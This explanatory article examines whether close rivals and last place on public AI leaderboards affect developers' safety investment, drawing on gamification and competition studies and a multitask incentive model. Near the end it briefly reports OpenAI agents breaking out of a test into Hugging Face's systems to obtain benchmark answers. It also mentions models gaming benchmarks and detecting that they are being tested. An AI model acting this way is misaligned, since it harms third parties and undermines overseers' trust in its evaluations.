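# Public AI leaderboards and safety investment: the effect of close rivals and of last place

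## AI leaderboards and the claim about close rivals

A public AI leaderboard is a published ranking of artificial intelligence models, or their developers, by score. Most of the attention goes to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, and to the few companies that develop them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and DeepSeek. When one of these companies releases a model, outside organisations test it and add it to their leaderboards, and a company that places well tends to advertise its ranking.

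Teachers and game designers used leaderboards long before that, and two claims are common in the literature on their use: that a leaderboard motivates people whose scores are close together, and that it discourages those at the bottom. If these claims also held for AI developers, they would matter for safety as well as market share, because a company in a hurry may take less care over what it releases. It is far from obvious that they do hold, and it is also unclear what a motivated developer would do more of, since it could work harder on whatever the leaderboard ranks without doing more on safety.

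### Who runs the rankings and who reads them

Arena, formerly LMArena, runs the best-known ranking. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer side by side, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The votes feed a public leaderboard, and LMArena compared the set-up to a tournament.

Arena raised $200 million in October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, and claims tens of millions of visitors a month, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (*短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元*, 2026). Individuals use Arena free, and the company makes its money from a service, launched in September 2025, that sells detailed analyses of model performance to AI developers and other businesses. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) put the annualised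 revenue from paid evaluations at $100 million and reported that every major AI lab uses the leaderboard. So some of the companies Arena ranks are also its paying customers, an awkward arrangement that TechCrunch highlighted in its headline *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks*.

TechCrunch also described Arena as an influence on funding, product launches and publicity, which suggests that its readers include investors, business customers choosing a model, journalists and the developers themselves. LMArena told its users that their votes had already changed how labs train models and which ones they release. The company relies on those users' unpaid work and so has a reason to play up its own importance, and its statement does not show that any particular lab changed course. Still, the claim is not absurd, since labs pay for the data.

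Arena's main table is a capability leaderboard, which ranks models by how well they perform tasks or please users. Two others often mentioned are the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, from a company that tests models independently, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. Both combine each model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into a single number, without using votes.

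Safety leaderboards are newer and come in two kinds. Some grade companies on their practices. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for example, a panel of seven experts gives nine developers letter grades. Other leaderboards test how models behave. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that measures how reliably a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

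The same organisation can run both a capability and a safety leaderboard. By early October 2026, Arena had added a ranking for alignment, which roughly means whether a model behaves as people intend. According to IT之家, Arena checks whether a model takes actions nobody asked for, attributes statements or facts to the wrong source, or falsely reports that it has finished a task. Several OpenAI models were near the top of Arena's preliminary table, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 ranked sixth and its Claude Fable ninth. Artificial Analysis launched its safety index in December 2026.

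One developer can hold several places on a table of models, so two neighbouring entries may not be rivals. To measure how close two developers are, one has to choose a model to represent each, usually its best, and the answer may change with the choice. A table that grades companies avoids this problem but reduces everything a company does to one grade.

### Where the two claims come from

The claims come from the study of gamification, which is the use of game elements such as points, badges and leaderboards in ordinary activities. *How gamification motivates* (Sailer, Hense and colleagues, 2017) states both in a short passage that later writers have copied widely. It cites Kevin Werbach and Dan Hunter, who wrote a handbook on gamification, for the view that leaderboards motivate players who need only a few more points to reach the next level or position, but demotivate players at the bottom.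 It adds that competition is more likely to do good when the competitors perform at about the same level, citing a 1980 review by the education researcher Robert Slavin and a 2014 experiment by Richard and Amy Landers.

The *proximity claim* is that a leaderboard raises effort mainly among competitors whose scores are close. The *last-place claim* is that a leaderboard lowers effort among those at the bottom. Rank proximity is how close a competitor's score is to that of the next competitor above or below.

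Sailer and colleagues' passage treats two kinds of closeness as one: the distance to the next place, which is Werbach and Hunter's point, and how well matched the competitors are, which is the point about equal performance. In a classroom the two may usually coincide, but among AI developers they can differ. A small company may trail a much larger one by two points with a fraction of its computing power, and two equally strong companies may be far apart in the ranking for months because one has just released a model and the other is about to.

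The cited handbook, Werbach and Hunter's *For the Win*, first published in 2012, offers practitioners' advice. Penn Today described the pair as lawyers and World of Warcraft players who created the first university course on gamification, at the Wharton business school. Werbach told Knowledge at Wharton, in an interview about the revised edition, that a lot of the book was "very practical how-to guidance", built around six steps from defining objectives to deploying the finished system. The advice may well be good, since the pair had watched many such systems succeed and fail, but it comes without a comparison group or an estimate of how large the effect is.

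Werbach did have a story that fits the last-place claim. According to a retelling in HRO Today (2013), a magazine for personnel managers, Disney tracked how fast its housekeeping staff worked and displayed the results on a leaderboard. Workers began to worry about taking bathroom breaks, some who saw themselves near the bottom expected to be fired, and productivity fell. The story is limited as evidence because everyone on the board was under surveillance, and HRO Today does not report whose output dropped. Fear of being fired is also different from discouragement at having no chance of first place.

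Slavin's review covered 28 field experiments, each at least two weeks long, that compared students using cooperative learning methods with control groups. Slavin (1988) later summarised the results as better relations between groups, more mutual concern and higher self-esteem, with gains in achievement where the group's reward depended on what each member had individually learned. These findings concern working together and do not cover the distance between rivals on a scoreboard.

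The remaining citation, *An Empirical Test of the Theory of Gamified Learning* (Landers and Landers, 2014), is the most relevant. It randomly assigned students to do a wiki project with or without a leaderboard, and those with the leaderboard worked on their projects more often. *Examining Evidence for Leaderboards and Learning* (NeoAcademic, 2015), a plain-language account of the study, explains that the instructor wanted to reduce procrastination because most students in earlier terms had worked on the project only in the week before the deadline. The leaderboard therefore rewarded time spent, for instance by listing who had made the most edits after one month, after two months, and by the end of the course. Taking part was optional and earned no marks. The experiment is sound evidence that a leaderboard can raise effort, but the reported comparison is between having a leaderboard and having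 none, so it does not show whether students who were close together in the rankings did most of the extra work, or whether those at the bottom did less.

The source that states the two claims outright offers them as advice, and the two sources that offer data did not test them. The claims may still be true, but the chain of citations supports them less than it seems to. *Effectiveness of gamification in education* (Schlag, Sailer and colleagues, 2025) extends the chain by citing Landers and Landers for the view that any competitive task needs participants with a common level of knowledge.

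Schlag and colleagues also distinguish absolute leaderboards, which display every participant and score, from relative ones, which show each person only the neighbours directly above and below. A teacher worried about the weakest student can switch to a relative leaderboard or make the board anonymous. Public AI leaderboards are absolute and name the developers, so a developer in last place cannot hide its position from customers, investors and staff.

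### What outsiders can see of safety investment

Safety investment means the money, staff, computing power and release time that a developer spends on making its models safer or testing whether they are safe. Almost all of it happens inside the company, so the public sees only signs of it, and each sign leaves out something important.

| Sign | What outsiders can observe | What usually stays hidden |
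|---|---|---|
| Test time | Release dates, and sometimes how long outside testers had access to a model | How long the developer's own staff tested it, and whether a launch date cut the work short |
| Published evaluations | Model cards (a developer's own description of a model and its test results), research papers, benchmark scores | Tests that the developer ran and did not publish, and how hard the testers tried to bring out dangerous behaviour |
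| Safeguards, such as refusal training and filters | How often a released model gives dangerous help, including when users try to trick it | What the safeguards cost, and what protects models in use only inside the company |
| Staff | Authors of safety papers, job advertisements, public resignations | Total headcount, and how much computing power the safety teams receive |
| Written commitments | The safety framework, a published policy on which dangers the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them, along with any revisions | Whether managers kept to it when keeping to it was expensive |

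None of these signs is an amount of money, and even professional graders of safety practices have to ask companies about some of them. The Future of Life Institute works from model cards, papers and benchmark results, then surveys the companies on matters where the public record is thin, such as outside evaluations and whistleblower protection.

The visible signs of safety investment can also change when the investment itself does not. The Institute lists ways for each company to improve its future grade "with relatively modest effort". One of its suggestions for several companies is to publish a whistleblower policy, which takes very little effort compared with months of testing. A developer that did a great deal of careful work but published none of it could also look negligent.

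Tests of the models themselves are harder to satisfy with paperwork, but they measure the result, not how much the developer invested to achieve it. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through the developer's own service, under the same conditions a malicious customer would face, and runs openly downloadable models on its own machines without a separate safety filter. A good score for a closed model might therefore come from long work on the model or from a filter placed in front of it. IT之家 reported that AI labs had found in 2026 that their models could score highly by catering to a benchmark's rules without having the matching ability. Arena, announcing its new funding, argued that a fixed benchmark stops working once a model detects that it is being tested. Both remarks were about evaluation in general, but there is no reason to think safety tests are immune to these problems.

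Written commitments are the easiest sign to follow over time, because anyone can compare the old text with the new. They also refer to rivals more openly than the other signs do. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally when they neared a danger line, and that some of them cited conditions about competitors' actions. Such a condition, called a competitor clause, lets a developer relax a commitment if its rivals do not match it. These clauses are good evidence that developers consider each other when deciding how much safety to promise, but they do not show whether leaderboards have any effect, since a company can fear a rival whose score is far from its own.

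### Four questions

With two claims and two kinds of leaderboard, there are four things to find out:

1. When developers stand close together on a capability leaderboard, do they try harder, and what happens to their safety investment?
2. Does a developer at the bottom of a capability leaderboard give up, and does its safety work suffer or benefit?
3. When developers stand close together on a safety leaderboard, do they invest more in safety?
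4. Does a developer at the bottom of a safety leaderboard stop trying to improve?

If the answer to the first part of question 1 is yes, safety could suffer. Suppose two developers are a few points apart and one has a new model ready, but its safety team wants three more weeks of testing. During those weeks the rival keeps the higher place, along with any customers and headlines it brings. The extra tests will not raise the model's score on a capability leaderboard, and fixing a problem they uncover may even lower it. Computing power and skilled staff time spent on the next model's abilities also can't go to reducing its hazards. A close race would then increase effort, as expected from the gamification literature, but partly by taking time, computing power and staff away from safety.

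This conflict hardly arose in Landers and Landers's course, because the instructor chose what to rank. The students were spending too little time on the project, so the leaderboard counted their edits. Arena's voters, by contrast, see two answers and cannot tell whether anyone checked if either model could help someone build a bomb.

This trade-off does not always hold. A developer in a close race may attract enough investment to pay for more safety work as well as more work on its ranking. Some work helps with both, since a model that stops falsely claiming to have finished jobs is safer and more pleasant to use. A company with a valuable position also has more to lose from a public disaster. The effect of last place is just as hard to predict. A developer there might give up on reaching the top and take its time over testing, or it might skip testing in the hope of catching up.

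A safety leaderboard comes closer to measuring the desired outcome, but still doesn't match it exactly. Artificial Analysis deliberately began its index with harms that nearly everyone condemns and left bias, manipulation and data privacy for later versions. A developer that wanted to overtake a close rival could put all its effort into refusals, climb several places, and spend nothing on the dangers the index does not yet cover.

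## What experiments on people show about rank and effort

Landers and Landers varied only whether students had a leaderboard. Students who had one interacted with their wiki project 29.61 more times on average, but the average doesn't show which students did the extra work. The experiment also didn't vary how close students were to their rivals, so it can't show whether that closeness affects how hard people work. According to NeoAcademic's account, the result does not show that leaderboards always help learning.

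The class records can't show whether rank affects effort. Keen students tend to end up next to other keen students, so a link between close rivals and many edits might reflect only keenness. Similarly, a student in last place may have stopped working because of the low rank, or may rank low because of not working. To separate cause from effect, researchers themselves have to assign the rank, gap or rivals, preferably at random. Several have done so, with conflicting results.

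### Close rivals

Social comparison theory, which the psychologist Leon Festinger set out in 1954, holds that people judge their abilities by comparing themselves with others, and that they want to improve, catch up with anyone ahead and protect any lead they have. Garcia, Tor and Schiff (2013) reviewed later research in *The Psychology of Competition* and concluded that rivalry is stronger when the task matters to the person, when the rival is similar, and when the two know each other well. In one experiment they describe, people did better in a shape-recognition contest when their rival's performance was closer to their own. College basketball players felt the strongest rivalry towards nearby teams with similar past results and academic standing.

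Most of this research concerns how similar two competitors are, which writers on gamification often confuse with how close their scores are. Colusso, Hsieh and Munson tested the two separately in *Designing Closeness to Increase Gamers' Performance* (2016). They recruited 425 people online to play Flappy Bird, a game in which the player steers a bird past pipes, and showed them their score beside a target after each round. One group saw an accurate bar chart with the target labelled as the leader's score. For a second group, the label read "Similar player". A third group saw the leader's score on a chart with a distorted scale, which made their own score look closer to it. The average best score was 11.2 pipes in the first group, 16.5 in the second and 15.2 in the third.

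Both kinds of closeness seemed to help, but only among the 340 players with gaming experience. Colusso and colleagues suspected that the novices were exploring the game and did not much care about the target. The evidence is also weaker than the very small reported p-values suggest, because scores varied far more from player to player than the statistical model assumed. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads puts the gain from the "similar player" label at about 2.4 standard errors, which is fairly strong, and the gain from the distorted chart at about 1.9, close to the usual cut-off for ruling out chance. The label and the chart changed only how close the target seemed, so the experiment is evidence that people who care about a game try harder, or at least score better, when the target looks reachable.

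In *How do one's peers on a leaderboard affect oneself?*, Leung (2018) changed the real gaps between members' scores on MovieLens, a film recommendation website whose members contribute ratings and descriptive tags. Leung put more than 1,000 members into groups of 10, 20 or 50, each with its own leaderboard, so that scores were close together in some groups and spread out in others. Members with the same record of activity were placed in different groups by chance, so Leung could attribute later differences in their activity to the other members of their groups.

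Leung expected wide gaps between scores to discourage people, because moving up a place would take more work. As expected, in groups of 10, each extra point in the standard deviation of the group's scores (a measure of their spread) cut a member's contributions over four weeks by about 3.5%. In groups of 50, however, the same change raised contributions by about 6%.

A survey after the experiment offers a possible explanation. In the groups of 10, 66% of those who replied had compared themselves with the leader, against 22% in the groups of 50. A wider spread may put the leader of a small group out of reach. People in a large group may instead compare themselves with their immediate neighbours, and can still close a slightly wider gap. Leung calls this explanation speculative, and only 30% of members answered the survey. A few very active members also did much of the rating and tagging, although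 leaving out the top five did not change the result.

The proximity claim therefore held only in the small groups. Frontier AI has few serious competitors, so the groups of 10 are the closer comparison, at least in size.

Leung's members also changed what they did. Total contributions were 22% higher in the two weeks after the leaderboard appeared than in the two weeks before, but the number of ratings fell slightly and all of the growth came from tags. Concerned that people might be entering junk tags for points, Leung checked 300 tags and found a dozen that were questionable and one that was obviously wrong. The extra work was mostly good, but it was not spread evenly across what the website needed.

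### Places that matter

*Ranks and rivals* (Garcia, Tor and Gonzalez, 2006) found that rivals ranked second and third were more competitive than rivals ranked 202nd and 203rd, and less willing to accept a deal that would leave both sides better off. Both pairs were one place apart, so closeness to each other does not fully explain how competitive rivals are.

*Eyeing the Competition*, a short article from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, describes one of the choices. Participants could take a 5% increase in earnings for both themselves and their rival, or 10% for themselves and 25% for the rival. Those ranked near the top tended to take the 5%. Another version offered $500 each, or $600 for the participant and $800 for the rival. Highly ranked people were more inclined than people in the middle of the table to choose $500 each, which left them $100 worse off and their rival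 $300 worse off than the alternative.

Garcia, Tor and Gonzalez also found more rivalry near the bottom of a ranking and near a meaningful cut-off in the middle, as well as near the top. For instance, the companies ranked 500th and 501st have more to compete over than those ranked 103rd and 104th, because only the 500th gets onto the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies.

In *Rankings, Standards, and Competition*, Tor and Garcia (2007) examined what triggers this rivalry. People ranked third and fourth became competitive when one stood to overtake the other in the ranking, but not when one only stood to lose to the other on a single task. People ranked 203rd and 204th kept cooperating in both cases. Those near the top would let a rival pass them if the same deal moved them closer to first place. By analogy, a developer that loses on one benchmark but keeps its overall rank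 might be fairly relaxed about it.

Tor and Garcia found a similar pattern in Major League Baseball, where highly ranked teams were less willing than mid-table teams to trade outstanding players with each other. An advantage over studies that used imaginary bonuses is that these were real decisions by organisations with a lot of money at stake. However, they are harder to interpret, because a top team may have other reasons for keeping its best players.

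These studies measured rivalry rather than effort, which is a problem for using them to support the proximity claim. In a later replication, mentioned in the 2013 review by Garcia and colleagues, the more profitable option also took extra work, so the competitive choice meant working less. A close rival near the top made people turn down gains that would have helped the rival more. For this reason, the Program on Negotiation worried that published ratings of business schools might discourage the schools from cooperating. AI developers might similarly forgo a shared safety test or an agreement to delay a release, without anyone working harder.

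### Leaderboards that show only the neighbours

If nearby rivals motivate people and distant ones discourage them, a leaderboard that shows people only their closest rivals should work better than a full one. Researchers in Hong Kong have tried such a leaderboard twice, in online courses for postgraduates.

*From top to bottom* (2021), by Bai, Hew and colleagues, compared a full leaderboard in one course, with 24 students, and a neighbours-only board in another, with 26. The team included Michael Sailer, lead author of the passage that popularised the two claims. By the end of term, the bottom third on the full board enjoyed the course less than the top third, averaging 4.7 against 5.7 on a seven-point scale, though their marks were almost the same. On the neighbours-only board, enjoyment did not differ significantly between the thirds, but the top third averaged 91 marks and the bottom third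 69. Students on that board reported making little effort to climb.

Hiding the top of the table may have spared students' feelings and removed their reason to hurry. However, their ranks depended on how much of the coursework they chose to do, and the two courses had different subjects and teachers. The bottom third of the second course may simply have been weaker or less interested. Bai and colleagues did not directly compare the two boards.

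*How different gamified leaderboards affect individual students' learning engagement* (Bai and Hew, 2025) compared two leaderboards in a course that the same team taught twice. The 24 students who took it in autumn 2021 saw the full leaderboard, while the 23 who took it the following spring saw only the two students ranked just above them and the two just below. The neighbours-only class did better. Its top third averaged 88 in the final assessment, against 71 for the top third of the full-leaderboard class, and its middle third averaged 85 against 73. Its bottom third averaged 81 against 77, a difference that could easily be chance, but those students did complete far more optional tasks, typically 15 against 8.

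The groups compared had seven or eight students each, and the students were not randomly assigned to the two terms. The top third of the neighbours-only class had also scored about twice as high as the top third of the other class on a test before the course began. That gap was not statistically significant with so few students, but it is large enough to cast doubt on the difference at the end of the course.

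A neighbours-only board also shows fewer rivals and hides how far away the top is, so a better result cannot be attributed to the closeness of rivals alone. One student in the middle of the neighbours-only board said they worked harder because they didn't know who else was ahead.

The results from the full leaderboards are more relevant to AI, where everyone can see the whole table. They do not fit the last-place claim very well. In 2021 the bottom third finished less than one mark behind the top third, and in the later study it finished about six marks ahead. Some of these students were clearly unhappy, and one wrote that ranking last "makes me feel very incompetent", but their marks show no sign that they gave up.

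### After coming last

The most careful study of last place contradicts the claim. For *First-place loving and last-place loathing* (final version in *Management Science*, 2019), Gill, Kissová and colleagues (2015) brought 306 students into a laboratory at Oxford in sessions of 17. In each of six rounds, the students spent three minutes finding words in a grid of letters and three minutes adding pairs of numbers, with a point for every correct answer. Everyone earned £2.50 a round regardless of score. In 15 of the 18 sessions, students learned their rank after each round. Students in the other three saw only their own score.

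Gill and colleagues used ties to isolate the effect of being told a rank. Comparing high-ranked students with low-ranked ones would have been misleading, because able students rank high in one round and score well in the next whatever anyone tells them, and students who have had an unlucky round usually improve. Suppose two students both score 85 and tie for eighth place. One is told eighth and the other ninth, at random. Because only chance separates them, if the students in such pairs consistently behave differently afterwards, the rank they heard must be the cause. For the first round, the researchers also compared students in different sessions who had the same score but different ranks because of who else happened to turn up.

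Flat pay rules out money as another explanation, since nobody could earn more by climbing the ranking. The students were also drawn at random from a large pool and had little reputation to protect in front of the others, so their response was close to a pure reaction to rank.

The reaction to rank was U-shaped. Compared with the average among students who were told their rank, effort (measured as points scored) was 21% higher after a first place, 13% higher after a last place, and more than 10% lower after a ninth or tenth place, in the middle of the ranking. Even the students in the middle scored more than those who never learned their rank. Whether students learned their rank privately or in front of everyone made no significant difference.

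The two ends of the U rest on very few cases, since only five of the 350 observations that the method could use came from students in first place and four from students in last. Tied students were also usually about two places apart, so the researchers never compared last place with the middle directly and instead pieced the curve together from many small steps. A smooth U fitted to all the data is statistically convincing (p = 0.007), but less so without adjustments for age, gender and similar traits (p = 0.051). When only ties within a single session are used, the estimates keep the same shape but are too imprecise to rule out chance. The study is good evidence that being in last place does not necessarily lower effort, but weaker evidence that it raises effort by as much as 13%.

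Garcia and colleagues' review describes an experiment in which people were told they had come 4th, 51st or 96th out of 100 on a survival exercise and then dealt with the person one place below. Among those who wanted to outperform others, people near the top or bottom were less willing to share information than people in the middle. A follow-up that let participants harm the other person's work produced the same pattern, so people near the bottom evidently still cared about their rank.

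In *How leaderboard positions shape our motivation* (2023), Na and Han studied the effects of repeated failure. They asked students in Seoul to write descriptive tags for pictures of furnished rooms, supposedly to train an AI system for interior design, and analysed the results of 111 students. After each of five rounds, a fake leaderboard showed about half of the students in first or second place out of ten, and the rest in ninth or tenth.

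The low-ranked students felt much less competent than the high-ranked students, averaging 3.3 against 4.7 on a seven-point scale. They still wrote more tags in the fifth round than in the first, while the high-ranked students did not. Measuring only how the students felt would have missed this increase.

Students could earn a point by writing a tag or by clicking on an object in the picture, and clicking took almost no thought. Over the five rounds, the high-ranked students clicked more and spent less time on tags, yet they reported trying harder than the low-ranked students did. They had found an easy way to defend their position. A leaderboard that gives equal credit for easy and difficult work encourages people to choose the easy work.

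In Na and Han's experiment, the low-ranked students' effort rose until the fourth round and slipped in the fifth. The researchers took this as a hint that some were about to give up, but the experiment ended after that round, so they couldn't confirm it.

The last-place claim has some support from interviews. Leung cites a study of an app that encouraged shopkeepers to save energy by keeping their doors closed in winter. Low scorers seemed demotivated and high scorers motivated. The researchers interviewed 18 people, and as Leung points out, low scorers may differ from high scorers in many ways besides their rank.

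### Contests with real stakes

Professional golfers have much more to win than the participants in most of these experiments did. Jennifer Brown's *Quitters Never Win* (2011) compared tournaments that Tiger Woods entered, in the years when he dominated the sport, with tournaments that he skipped. Other skilled players did worse when Woods played, taking about 0.2 more strokes in the first round and about 0.8 more over the whole tournament. The difference grew when Woods was on a winning streak and disappeared during his weaker periods, which suggests that his rivals were reacting to their chances of winning. The effect is small, and these players were among the best in the world, far from last place. Still, it supports the intuition behind both claims, that competitors have less reason to try when the leader is out of reach.

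Programmers respond in more mixed ways. Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2016), in *Performance Responses to Competition Across Skill Levels in Rank-Order Tournaments*, studied contests on TopCoder, a platform that assigned competitors to separate groups at random. Adding competitors to a group lowered the performance of most people in it but raised that of the most skilled. The effect may also depend on how uncertain the problem is. According to Leung, an earlier study of coding contests found that as the number of competitors grew from 15 to 19, average effort fell on problems with little uncertainty and rose on highly uncertain ones. Frontier AI research surely resembles the highly uncertain problems.

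Kaggle is the closest of these settings to an AI leaderboard. It hosts machine-learning contests in which competitors submit predictions repeatedly and a public table shows each submission's score. The table could drive some people to quit and others to defend or improve their place. Lemus and Marshall (2021), in *Dynamic Tournament Design*, found that the public leaderboard improved contest results on average. That is good enough for an organiser who wants the best possible model, even if some competitors drop out, but it is less reassuring for anyone who cares about what each competitor does.

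Performance in real contests is also an imperfect guide to effort. Leung cites research on professional weightlifters, who did systematically worse the closer they were to the top of the ranking. Pressure and risky choices are much likelier explanations than reduced effort, and either could also affect a company.

### Why the results conflict

Leung's study and one by Gill and colleagues both used random tie-breaks, but they disagree about how rank affects effort. On MovieLens, Leung found that members who lost a tie-break and landed between 2nd and 10th place contributed 10% more over the next day than those who won one. Between 11th and 50th place, losers contributed 8% less. Leung estimated that motivation rises and then falls down the ranking, peaking at around 10th place. In Gill and colleagues' Oxford sessions of 17 people, 9th and 10th were the most discouraging places.

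The freedom to leave may explain part of this. Discouraged people often leave, and a MovieLens member could do so by closing the page, but the Oxford students had agreed to sit in a laboratory for 90 minutes without the internet or anything else to do. Gill and colleagues considered whether the lack of alternatives had exaggerated their results and doubted it, partly because another experiment had found that people respond less strongly to incentives when they have nothing else to do.

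Group size also affects effort. Garcia and colleagues' review describes a quiz, with a prize for the fastest, in which students finished faster when they believed they had 10 competitors rather than 100. The researchers kept the odds of winning comparable, so the difference probably came from how personal the contest felt. Last place out of 10 or 17 is also only a few good rounds from the top. The places that discouraged people in Leung's study, from 11th down, did not exist in the smallest groups.

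Rank affects effort differently through pay than through pride. When a prize goes to the winner, someone far behind has little to gain from trying harder, and economists call the resulting fall in effort the discouragement effect. Brown's golfers had this incentive to ease off. The Oxford students did not, because their pay was flat, and they may have worked harder after coming last just because they disliked being last. Most of the evidence against the last-place claim comes from settings where rank did not affect pay.

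People may also become discouraged over time. Each round at Oxford produced a new ranking, so a student in last place could start again ten minutes later. Na and Han's students had a running total and began to flag after four bad results. In the 2021 study by Bai and colleagues, the top and bottom thirds of the full leaderboard reported similar enjoyment before the course and halfway through it, with a significant gap only at the end of the ten weeks. An experiment lasting one afternoon would not detect discouragement that takes months to develop.

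The explanation that fits the most results is that people work harder when catching up looks possible. Colusso and colleagues raised scores by making a target seem nearer. Golfers knew how good Woods was, and did worse. The Oxford students who came last never saw anyone else's score, so they could not tell whether they had missed 16th place by one point or by thirty. Na and Han kept the gap between first and last place to between 8 and 12 points so that nobody would think the contest was hopeless. The two experiments that most clearly show people working harder at the bottom therefore did not show them a hopeless gap, which is what is supposed to make them stop. Testing the last-place claim would require putting people in last place and varying how far behind they were, which neither team did.

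## How a developer's incentives differ from a player's

The Oxford students studied by Gill and colleagues responded to rank only because of how it made them feel, since no money depended on it. A company has no feelings of its own and responds instead to revenue, investors, the law, and whether good researchers will work for it. It also has several jobs to do at once, can let some of the harm from bad work fall on outsiders, and can ignore a ranking it dislikes while staying in business.

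### Money in place of pride

On a capability leaderboard, money probably strengthens both claims. If customers and investors favour the higher-ranked of two developers, a developer two points behind a rival can gain by closing the gap, while one forty points behind gains little by making up five. The golfers who faced Tiger Woods are therefore a better guide than the Oxford students to how a company at the bottom would behave. Unlike the golfers, though, such a company can sell a cheaper model and compete on price.

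A place on a safety leaderboard earns a developer money only if somebody pays for safety. Where customers choose by price and ability, neither overtaking a close rival on safety nor coming last changes a company's revenue. The claims that close rivals and last place affect safety investment then depend on developers' pride.

Pride may still affect a developer's decisions, because people run companies. Garcia and colleagues concluded that rivalry is stronger between similar people who know each other and care about the task, and the heads of the leading developers fit that description well. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, used to work at OpenAI, for example. Personal rivalry could shift the budget toward either capability or safety, depending on whether an executive cares more about having the world's best model or about not being called reckless.

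The need to keep staff is a more promising incentive for safety. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, had accused technology companies of "gambling with our lives". It also reported that Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, had put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at up to 10%. A company that wants to keep people with these worries has a reason to invest in safety. But neither man was complaining about a grade, and it is a guess that a low place on a safety leaderboard would upset staff who already know far more about their employer than the graders do.

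A developer's incentives would be more like a player's if a founder had enough control to spend shareholders' money on winning for its own sake, or if a board tied executives' bonuses to a ranking. They would also be more alike if customers paid more for a safer model, because a higher safety grade would then bring in revenue, as a higher capability score does.

### One budget, several tasks

A Flappy Bird player can only put more or less effort into one task, while a developer has to divide its people and computing power among several. The economics of that choice goes back to *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), which analyzes how an employer should pay someone who has several tasks when only some of them are measurable. Its leading example was a proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills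 and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the tests didn't measure. The paper notes that in 1989 a teacher in South Carolina passed test answers to her geography students to improve her own rating.

The formal argument uses the example of a builder working on someone's home. The builder spends time *t*₁ on courtesy, detail and good advice, and time *t*₂ on finishing punctually. The homeowner can measure only punctuality. How burdensome the builder finds the work depends only on the total time, *t*₁ + *t*₂, and up to some point the builder doesn't mind working. The builder earns a fixed sum plus a bonus for punctuality at rate α.

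If α is above zero, an hour spent on punctuality earns the builder money, while an hour spent on detail is just as burdensome and earns nothing. The builder therefore sets *t*₁ to zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that a job done with no attention to detail is worthless to the homeowner even if it is punctual, so the bonus makes the job worthless. If α is zero, the builder is willing to work the hours that are no burden and to divide them as the homeowner asks. The homeowner therefore does best by paying no bonus, even though punctuality is easy to measure.

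A developer differs from this builder in having its own reasons to do some safety work, such as avoiding a public disaster. In that case a reward for the measured task draws away only part of the effort from the other one. A small example with invented numbers gives an idea of how much. Suppose a developer has 100 units of staff time and computing power, of which it spends *c* on capability and *s* on safety, and that it values the result at

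*a*√*c* + *b*√*s*, with *c* + *s* = 100.

The square roots mean each extra unit achieves less than the one before. The weights *a* and *b* are the developer's rewards for the two kinds of work. The developer does best when one more unit would be worth the same in either kind of work, which happens when *c*/*s* = (*a*/*b*)².

| Situation | Reward for capability (*a*) | Reward for safety (*b*) | Units on capability | Units on safety |
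|---|---|---|---|---|
| No leaderboard | 1 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| A close rival makes capability work twice as rewarding | 2 | 1 | 80 | 20 |
| A rival far ahead makes it half as rewarding | 0.5 | 1 | 20 | 80 |

With a close rival, safety work falls from 50 units to 20, although the developer cares about safety as much as before. In the last row, a developer that has given up on catching the leader moves its resources into safety, so on these assumptions the last-place claim would be good news for safety.

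The example shows which way the shares move, but the amount spent on safety also depends on the total budget, which may not stay at 100 units. Investors may invest heavily in a close race, and if the budget grew to 250 units, a one-fifth share would bring safety spending back to 50. They may also abandon a company in last place, and if its budget fell below 62.5 units, even a four-fifths share would leave safety with less than its original 50.

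The conflict is also weaker when the two tasks help each other. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, if teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach higher ones, rewarding test scores becomes more attractive. Tools that trace why a model failed at an ordinary task might also help researchers find dangerous behaviour, and a developer would then get some safety as a by-product of the race.

Another remedy in the paper is to give the tasks to different people, with strong rewards for those whose output is easy to measure and weak rewards for the rest. For a developer, that would mean a safety team with its own computing budget and pay that didn't depend on rankings or launch dates. This only works as long as senior managers leave the budget alone and listen when the team asks for more time, and those managers are the people under the most pressure from the race.

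The employer in the model can also stop paying for the measured task. Nobody can do that to frontier developers, because the reward for a high capability score comes from thousands of separate customers and investors. But the organisations that run the leaderboards could include safety tests in their main score, so that at least the testable part of safety would count.

### Harm that falls on others

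Holmstrom and Milgrom also pointed out that workers on piece rates may neglect a machine that belongs to their employer, whereas owners have reason to look after their own. Similarly, a developer will protect its own reputation unprompted, but it does not have the same reason to protect a bank or power station that its model might damage, because it does not own them.

In July 2026, it emerged that OpenAI agents had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find the answers to a benchmark. Porcaro (2026) reports in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible, and that at least four breaches had come to light by the end of the month. The known damage was slight, but others bore most of it.

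Suppose a hypothetical safety test costs $10 million and lowers the chance of a $1 billion accident by two percentage points. On average it prevents $20 million of harm, so society should want it. But a company that expected to pay only a quarter of the damage would save just $5 million on average, so it would skip the test even if it had no rivals. A close race on capability gives the company another reason to skip the test if testing would delay a release. A safety leaderboard could increase safety investment, but even a large increase might leave it too low.

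The obvious remedy is to make the company pay for all the harm. Under most American accident law, victims must show that the defendant was negligent, meaning that it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the defendant pays no matter how careful it was. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, gives the example of tiger owners, who in many places are responsible for anyone their tiger hurts. Courts also apply strict liability to some activities that remain dangerous even when everyone is careful, such as blasting with dynamite. Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, argues that advanced AI belongs in this category.

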